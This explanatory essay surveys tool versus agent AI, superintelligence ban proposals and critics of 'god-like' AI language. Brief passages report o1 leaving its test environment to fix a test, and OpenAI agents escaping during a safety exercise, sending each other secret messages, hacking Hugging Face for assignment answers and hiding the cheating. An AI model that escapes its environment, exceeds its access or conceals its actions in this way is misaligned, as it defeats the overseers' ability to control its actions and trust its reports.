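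In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, as an alternative to a single all-purpose system. Agents would be one of many products these services provide. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe, since a translator can know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Developing new services is also a task, so people could use AI to speed up AI research without any one agent rewriting itself.

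If a health ministry wanted a vaccine, one service could propose designs, another could look for flaws and a third could plan the factory, with officials choosing at each stage. Rival services could check one another, so the officials would not have to trust any single system. Drexler warned that such services could still help people build dangerous agents, strengthen bad actors and make addictive products. He wanted more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in the combined system.

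His model separates superhuman ability from agents, which may reassure someone who mainly fears AI with goals of its own. But it doesn't separate useful tools from superintelligence, because his services together would eventually outdo people at almost everything. A law against AI that exceeds people in most domains might therefore forbid the collection of services even if it allowed each one.

### Why agents might displace tools

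Gwern doubts that tools would survive competition with agents. People mostly want results rather than advice: a passenger wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute. A person who has to approve every step also slows the system down. If people take up a share *h* of the time in a process, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster, a relation known as Amdahl's law. When a human overseer accounts for half the delay in share trading, *h* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person.

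A person working with an AI tool may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Since then, the human's role has shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

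A cautious customer could accept a slower system for the sake of safety. Gwern also argues, more originally, that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree. If it is given the results of tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose the temperatures, it can start at 500 and halve the range with each test. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, on simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number required for an error of *ε* from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*).

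It also helps to let a system choose which computations to run. "Attention" lets a neural network concentrate on the most important parts of its input, and other methods let it spend longer on hard questions. Software can also choose the settings and structure of new networks, which researchers would otherwise adjust by hand. Finally, a system that acts can discover things that no existing record contains. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in its human game data.

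Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just report its answer. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, it will do better than the tool in those cases and equally well in the others. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, that they can take much more computation to train, and that regulation or fear of disaster may slow their adoption, but the pressure to use them would remain.

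The commercial argument is stronger than the one about learning. Many of Gwern's examples are choices a program can make internally, without acting in the world. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention, for instance, but it is plainly a tool because biologists decide what to do with each structure. AlphaGo played against itself entirely inside a computer. These cases are good reasons to let software choose what to compute, but much weaker reasons to let it send emails or run a laboratory without approval, unless it can't learn the job any other way. The proof has a similar gap because it compares how well tools and agents perform, but not how much damage each does when it is wrong.

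### What the spread of agents shows

By 2026 Gwern had proved right that people would want agents rather than mere tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories try to make AI more agent-like because their users want it. Programmers let agents such as Claude Code edit and test their software, whereas a tool would only suggest changes. Waymo's taxis drive people to their destinations, which is what Gwern said people really wanted from Google Maps.

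The record on learning is more mixed. Large language models acquired most of their knowledge as a tool would, by predicting text that people had already written. They learned more from this passive training than one would expect from Gwern's essay. But developers then quickly turned the models into agents by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for success, and by connecting them to browsers and other software.

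Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also argues that developers can't keep a model docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A much larger incident, in which an ordinary goal led agents to work around a restriction, came to light in July 2026. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office writes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents escaped during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to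 hide the cheating.

Tools are still in use, though. In the Swedish breast-screening trial and the Nairobi clinics, AI advised but professionals made the decisions. They are responsible for those decisions, and a mistake can kill a patient. The Swedish clinics also saved a lot of work while keeping doctors involved. Agents replace tools most readily where work is fast, mistakes are easy to undo, and no law or professional rule requires a person to decide. Software development meets these conditions much better than medicine does, and much of AI research is writing software.

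### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed a tool that might resist this pressure. Their "Scientist AI" would predict and explain without goals of its own. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

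An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their attempts to persuade. Scientist AI would instead treat each piece of writing as an event to explain. If someone writes on their website that a pill cures cancer, the system would record that they made the claim, then weigh possible reasons for it, such as that they sell the pill.

Scientist AI would also consider several theories instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose a coding agent wants to run a command, and Scientist AI has two theories about what the command would do. The first has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm. The second has a probability of 10% and implies a 30% chance. The overall chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the developer blocks anything above 1%, the agent can't run the command, even though it looks safe under the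 more likely theory.

Used this way, Scientist AI would restrain agents, and companies that sell agents might want it. Researchers could also use it to suggest hypotheses and experiments. But it has the same weakness as Karnofsky's tool. A person could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, and ask again, and a short program could do the same thousands of times an hour. Together, the predictor and the program would be an agent, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals. Bengio and his colleagues also set out a research plan rather than a finished system, so they still had to show that a very capable predictor would not acquire goals during training. If they succeed, they will be able to avoid building agents by accident, but people who want agents will still be able to build them.

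### Aguirre's limits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to bar AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let people develop systems that are strong in only one or two of these respects, with stricter rules for riskier systems. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in its field but neither autonomous nor general. A driverless car is autonomous and skilled, but it only drives. A chatbot is general and fairly intelligent, but does little until someone asks it to.

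He would also cap computing power, at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A computer running at that limit would use up the training allowance in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Computing power appeals to regulators because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so inspectors can count them, while nobody has a comparable way to measure autonomy.

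The cap matters because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. A model that is already general and intelligent may need only a short program and a few permissions to become an agent, as coding agents show. But the cap would weaken over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After four years, an ability that once took 10²⁷ operations would take 10²⁷/81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on ability, and each reduction would cover more of the models used in ordinary products.

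### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Both the announced and introduced versions would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it, but the sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between the two.

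The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the introduced text covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also gives the standard as exceeding human cognitive ability.

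Dropping "match" matters a lot because the summary would have outlawed a system that only equalled people, which would be AGI on most definitions. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition already covered a commercial product. The newer wording gives OpenAI a better defence, since the company could argue that Astra equals people in many domains but surpasses them in fewer than half.

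A court would still have trouble applying the bill's wording. It would need a list of domains to interpret "most domains", and the result could depend on whether programming counts as one domain or fifty. It would also have to decide whether "human performance" means that of an average person or an expert, which matters because today's models beat the average person at far more cognitive tasks than they beat specialists. On either reading, the bill would cover systems well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

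The bill also bans any system, regardless of its breadth, that is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first summary mentioned disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This test is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to carry out safely because the clearest proof that a system has this ability would be a catastrophe.

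To catch danger earlier, the sponsors added "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, a libertarian magazine, explains that the text defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. From its article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it is possible to identify five:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
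- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or extra help, to people designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may concern resistance to shutdown, because the September announcement proposed banning systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Each trait has some connection with the fear of losing control. A system that automates AI research could bring about the intelligence explosion Good described, and one that deceives people could hide its abilities from inspectors. But the traits are very different in kind. A system that helps design weapons makes people more dangerous, whereas one that modifies its own functions could become less predictable even if nobody intended harm.

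According to Reason, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, including for internal use. Roll Call also describes this part as a ban. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder. A company could investigate a warning sign and keep the system, but under a ban it would have to remove the ability or get rid of the system.

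The pause would start at once and apply to "advanced AI". Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap and the same figure the European Union uses to presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public. A future administration could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or quickly write lenient rules, depending on its view of AI.

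People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so an engineer who set out to build a better tutor, knowing that the model might also turn out to be good at hacking, could be in legal danger.

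### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. He is right about much of medical AI. AlphaFold and programs that read mammograms each work in one domain, need comparatively little training and have none of the known precursor traits.

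Reason argues that the bill would nevertheless outlaw AI that leading laboratories develop today. It quotes the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was due to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace means "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

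Sanders and Casar could reply that "automate" refers to the whole process of AI research, which people still direct. Under their summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to repair many systems rather than destroy them. But in the meantime, a company whose current model can hack into computers would still have to rely on prosecutors to be reasonable if possessing such a model were a crime. Reason's reading is the more natural one for the wording it quotes.

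Casar's assurance therefore holds for narrow medical systems but is doubtful for medical products that run on general models, such as the Nairobi assistant and Microsoft's MAI-DxO. A clinic might lose its assistant because the underlying model was good at hacking, even if no doctor ever used it for that. Researchers hoping for a breakthrough from the next general model would also have to wait for the department's rules.

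Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, called for a more measured approach. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and thought it might attract Republicans. When asked how a ban on this would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason. A narrower bill would need its own definition, and the obvious one, AI that automates AI research, would raise the same questions about coding agents.

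### Five systems, three tests

The bill tests for breadth of ability, training computation and dangerous capability. These tests often give different answers for the same familiar system. The answers below assume that the tutor and coding agent run on frontier models.

| System | Better than people in most domains? | 10²⁵ or more training operations? | Dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | None listed |
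| Driverless car | No | Probably not | None listed |
| Tutor built on a general model | Arguable | Yes | Not in lessons, but probably in the model |
| Coding agent | Arguable | Yes | Yes: hacking and AI research |
| Automated AI researcher | Not if it only does AI research | Probably | Yes, by definition |

AlphaFold is the easiest case. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. Even if every core had run at full speed, the total would have been under 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The driverless car passes too, although its makers rarely publish their training figures. It acts without approval and can kill a pedestrian, but traffic law already covers that danger, and a car can't use its skill at driving to take over a government.

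Of the useful products considered here, the tutor is the one the computation test harms most. Teaching fractions isn't dangerous, and a school would have no reason to think of the tutor as advanced AI. Its model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold because the developer trained it for thousands of other purposes. A developer could get below the threshold by training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller tutor might teach nearly as well, but someone would still need to have built the large model first.

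A coding agent could run on the same model as the tutor, with different software and permissions. A test of the finished product could allow the tutor and restrict the agent, whereas a test of the model has to treat them alike. Testing the product makes it easier for schools to use the tutor, but it does little to stop someone who obtains the model from turning it into a coding agent.

Breadth is a poor way to identify an automated AI researcher, which might be hopeless at law, medicine and poetry and still be the system most likely to produce a superintelligence. A computation threshold would probably cover it today but might miss a later, more efficient version. Only the capability test identifies it reliably, but that test would also cover coding agents that do part of the same job. A legislature that wanted to allow coding agents would have to specify how much of the research process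 an AI may carry out before a person must approve the next step. That is difficult to measure, though a laboratory's records of which experiments its staff chose would be a place to start.

A narrow tool can also be dangerous without bringing superintelligence closer. The sponsors' announcement cites AI-designed viruses as a warning about bioweapons. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre in California, used their Evo genome models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are no threat to people, and the researchers had kept the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. The largest model in the family, Evo 2, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the bill's threshold, and it can't do legal work or programming. A similar model trained on more dangerous data would pass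 the tests of breadth and computation and fail only the test of capability.

Chemistry has an even smaller example. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported that they had told their drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The company needs to predict toxicity to make safe medicines, so removing that capability would ruin the tool. Restricting access to such programs and checking orders for dangerous materials would reduce the danger while still letting chemists work.

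## Why is superintelligence described as a god, and who objects?

Most people who describe superintelligence as a god mean that it would know far more than people do, act on a huge scale and be impossible to overrule. Hardly anyone means it literally, although Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church devoted to AI in the 2010s. Still, many people associate the word "superintelligence" with religion as much as with engineering, and legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it. Critics think the comparison to a god does real damage, and some of them also reject the fear of superintelligence.

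### From a demon to a brand

Elon Musk supplied the best-known image in October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He compared the inventors of intelligent machines to the man in a story who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk thought such machines might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* also collects his tweets. In August he had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In another tweet he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one)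 for digital superintelligence.

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, compared superintelligence to a god rather than a demon in a *Financial Times* essay headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He thought the term "AGI" failed to convey how much was at stake, so he wrote "God-like AI". He meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his fear of "a force beyond our control or understanding". He urged companies to spend more on safety research, to cooperate instead of racing, and to accept some government oversight.

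Hogarth also writes that he can see why people want to believe the "evangelists" of God-like AI, who promise that it will solve humanity's biggest problems. He says this at the end of the essay, in a passage about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015 while her family waited for a new treatment. The Effective Altruism Forum post *FT: We must slow down the race to God-like AI* reproduces the passage. A god can save as well as destroy, which may be why the comparison appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else.

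Companies then began using the word as a brand. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November.

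### A threshold, a warning and a sales claim

Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability that a system either reaches or doesn't. Hogarth was giving a warning, and Zuckerberg was making a sales claim. People use the same word for all three, but each would need different evidence to support it.

Showing that a system is superintelligent would require comparing it with the best people in nearly every field. Warnings about superintelligence can be right about a much less capable system, since an AI that excelled only at hacking could still cause a disaster. Sales claims may have little to do with either that standard or those dangers. Zuckerberg said that personal superintelligence would help people reach their goals, create things and be better friends. An assistant can do much of that without outperforming every expert, and a machine that did outperform them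 all would raise bigger questions than these everyday uses do.

The meanings are easy to confuse because speakers often intend more than one of them. The company name Safe Superintelligence states a goal, implies that the goal is dangerous, and gives investors a reason to choose the company over its rivals. An executive who tells an audience that superintelligence is near could be making a forecast, warning of danger, or trying to raise money. Listeners need to know which before they can judge whether the statement is true.

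### The renaming order

President Trump has given the word a fourth use, as a name for all AI. In *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Walker (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and that US documents would adopt the "much more accurate" word "super". In the same speech he compared predictions of AI disaster to a hoax and said he would encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in".

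A week later, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The main reason it gives is that the technology's capacities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use (Schwartz, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), the accompanying fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Walker had already reported that "superior intelligence" won at least one earlier poll.

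Trump has a point that "artificial" is ambiguous. It can mean man-made, as in an artificial lake, or fake, as in an artificial flower. The historical reason is weaker. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and he and his co-authors were hardly modest. They conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they listed self-improvement among the topics to study. Replacing "artificial" with "super" removes the suggestion of fakery but also adds a claim about how good the systems are.

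The order changes much less than its title suggests. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order itself also uses the current legal definition of AI from *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. The definition fits superintelligence in the older sense poorly, because the main fear about such a machine is that it would pursue objectives nobody meant to give it.

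Officials began to use the name at once. According to Wiley's alert, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, was already updating its publications. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the new body, which includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

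Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and recommend whether it should replace the definition of AI in existing law. A week after the deadline, there had been no news of a definition. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, since the order doesn't seem to require him to publish one. Wiley's lawyers expected him to build on his September speech to the UN Security Council, which dealt with economic growth, model testing and the case against new international regulators. Those topics don't indicate how capable a system would have to be to count as super intelligence.

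### One word for a chatbot and a forbidden machine

The order came six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Federal agencies were therefore adopting a name for everyday software just as Congress received a proposal to outlaw something with nearly the same name:

| Who is using the word | A spam filter | A frontier model | A machine far better than the best people at nearly everything |
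|---|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Sanders–Casar bill, as introduced | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Most AI researchers | No | No | Yes |

The order spells the term with a space, but the two spellings sound the same, and writers already leave the space out. The summary at the top of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, gives the new official term as one word, "superintelligence". Dickey is mainly concerned with companies, which may find "SI" in federal documents while their contracts and state laws still refer to "AI". They will have to work out each time whether the two terms cover the same systems.

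Voters could make a more serious mistake. Suppose a veterans' hospital advertises for an SI system to book appointments in the same week that a committee debates a ban on superintelligence. Some people might conclude that Congress wants to forbid booking software, and others that the hospital is buying the machine scientists fear. This confusion harms both near-term beneficial AI and work on superintelligence risk, because it makes a useful tool seem sinister and a dangerous one seem routine. It also leaves federal employees without a short name for what the bill would ban, because they now use "SI" for ordinary tools such as spam filters too.

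### Does the image make AI seem inevitable?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence has always been political. He says the people who predict it most loudly are the ones building it. He objects to the story, summed up in the essay's subtitle, that God-like AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep everyone safe from it. In his view, when Altman and Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to develop the technology, they appear as reluctant guardians who alone understand the danger. They become "indispensable intermediaries" between civilisation and the thing that might destroy it. He adds that this role requires a great deal of capital, little regulation and decisions in few hands.

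The charge of inevitability applies to some speakers but not others. Hogarth used the most religious language of anyone here to argue for slowing down. A draft bill on AI data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would make no sense if superintelligence were bound to happen. The idea that nobody can stop AI comes from a different argument, that if one company holds back, a rival will go ahead. Right or wrong, that argument is about competition and doesn't depend on comparing AI to a god.

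O'Sullivan is more persuasive about the makers. Safe Superintelligence could hardly attract investors unless they believed that the danger was real and that its founders were unusually able to deal with it. But frightening people is an odd way to keep regulation light. O'Sullivan's own examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of the largest models share technical information with the government, and the British taskforce on frontier AI. The British government put Hogarth in charge of that taskforce two months after his essay, and the taskforce's successor tests companies' models. President Trump, who revoked Biden's order, wants light regulation and dismisses the warnings. He describes AI as super but not dangerous, which suits the companies better than describing it as a demon did. Stanciuc reports that six technology executives, including Musk, also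 signed the document Trump posted about the renaming.

A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, as when a flood insurer warns of floods. It makes sense, then, to look for evidence from people with less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Bengio had no frontier product to sell. O'Sullivan also argues that the rhetoric draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. Surveys and experiments can test this claim, since it is about what the public notices.

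### Does "superhuman" belittle people?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects even to "superhuman", a milder word than "god". Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes asking Bengio at a 2023 conference why he kept talking about "superhuman" AI. She pointed out that today's systems have no feelings, no sense of their place in the world and no moral intelligence, and asked how a machine without these things could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In her view, both enthusiasts and alarmists who use the word teach people to think less of themselves, because they treat being human as nothing more than the ability to calculate.

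Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" can mislead, but much depends on whether it is tied to a specific task. A crane is superhuman at lifting, and no builder feels diminished by it. But people often treat intelligence as a measure of a person's worth, so they can easily go from thinking a machine is better at intellectual tasks to thinking it is better than us. Naming the task, as in "superhuman at protein prediction", avoids the inference that "superhuman AI" encourages. Her phrase about solving problems faster is less accurate now that AI models have answered mathematical questions that defeated everyone for decades. Her main point still holds, because a machine can prove a theorem without caring about anyone.

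Vallor agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to build powerful, unpredictable systems into infrastructure and defence, and that governing them better is urgent. But she thinks nobody needs the word "superhuman" to argue for that. She is also certain that AI is "dark inside", with no conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute. The argument about risk doesn't depend on who is right, because an AI could outperform people whether or not it is conscious.

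### Does the idea carry an ideology?

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They link the two through TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, for example with indefinitely long lives, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices survive among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, mocks chief executives who promise utopia "any day now" for seven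 trillion dollars, a figure it attributes to Altman.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. The label has trouble explaining the central dispute, in which a transhumanist who hopes to escape death may want superintelligence as soon as possible, while a longtermist who fears extinction may want to ban it. If the same ideology supports both positions, it can't explain why someone holds either one. People can also use the language of safety to demand accountability, as the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* did.

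The history is still a good reason to ask who would benefit from AGI and who would be harmed by it. But it doesn't show whether engineers could build or control a superintelligence, because a machine built for bad motives could be just as powerful. The paper's most useful part may be its recommendation, which doesn't depend on the history. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system that is supposed to know everything. Engineers can test a bridge against the load specified in its design, but nobody can write a comparable test for a machine that is meant to do anything. Many people who fear superintelligence would gladly accept this policy, including some whom Gebru and Torres count among the ideologues.

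### Does it hide the people behind the system?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, that people who treat a large model as a mysterious creature are more likely to manage it badly. He proposed thinking of it as a form of collaboration between the people whose work went into it. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis, for example, draws on the work of thousands of teachers and textbook writers. Lanier wanted developers to trace each answer to the people who had influenced it most, so that those people could receive credit and perhaps payment.

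This objection has the clearest practical consequences. Hospitals need to know which patients supplied the data for a diagnostic system, because the system may work less well for other patients. Writers and artists can't claim payment for work that nobody admits to using. Litt (2026) makes a related complaint in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, that the usual language puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". The executive order made this worse by removing "artificial", the only word in the old name that suggested somebody made the technology.

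Lanier's picture is less accurate for systems that learn by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. People wrote the program and chose the game, but it didn't copy its moves from human players. Even where Lanier's picture is accurate, it doesn't make a system safe. A nuclear weapon also contains the work of thousands of people, and it would still be dangerous if we knew all their names.

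### The risk without the religion

The case for worrying about superintelligence would lose little except its most vivid language if all four objections succeeded and everyone stopped comparing AI to gods and demons. Without the comparison, the case is that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act better than people in most kinds of work. They can't yet make sure that such a system has the goals they intended, or that they could stop it if it didn't. If it were capable enough, and had access to enough computers, money or laboratories, it could do enormous harm before anyone regained control. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described this concern as "machines humans cannot control" when it announced the ban.

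The plain version doesn't require an all-powerful machine. Even Musk's demon analogy fits it, because the man with the holy water fails by relying on a safeguard he has never tested. Nobody thought the OpenAI agents were godlike when they broke out onto the internet in 2026 while looking for answers to an assignment.

It is also easier to challenge, which is an advantage. A critic can ask how capable is "capable enough", or whether people would really give such a system access to a laboratory. A reliable method of control would fully answer the argument. The comparison with a god discourages these questions, because testing an all-knowing being or guarding against an all-powerful one seems pointless. A very capable machine would still need chips, electricity and access to other people's computers, all of which people can guard. Plain language also makes the hopes for AI easier to test. A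 laboratory could check a claim that AI could halve the time it takes to find a drug for brain tumours, but "God-like AI will cure cancer" is a matter of faith.

Someone can reject the word "godlike" and still expect AI to become extremely powerful. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, was code-named Trinity, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer later said it had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture. A critic might reasonably have found the religious language pompous, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss the bomb's power for that reason, since the explosion was equivalent to more than 20,000 tons of TNT. It is just as easy to mistake a grand name for evidence of power, but a company can call its product superintelligence regardless of how intelligent it is.

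Vallor criticises the vocabulary but treats the danger of powerful systems as a separate question, which she takes seriously. O'Sullivan comes closer to merging the two when he contrasts suffering that is "actual" with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical". Superintelligence was theoretical when he wrote and still is a year later, but its absence today is poor evidence about the future. The atomic bomb was also theoretical in 1944, though that doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive. To judge how powerful AI will become, we have to look at what the systems can do and how fast they are improving.

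## Does talk of superintelligence distract the public from present uses and harms?

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial and O'Sullivan both complained that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes a humanities scholar who said that vivid thought experiments make AGI "a very easy thing to talk about" but don't make it the greatest risk. Researchers have tested parts of this argument.

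### The argument step by step

The critics rarely set out their reasoning in full, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did it for them:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
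2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts them.

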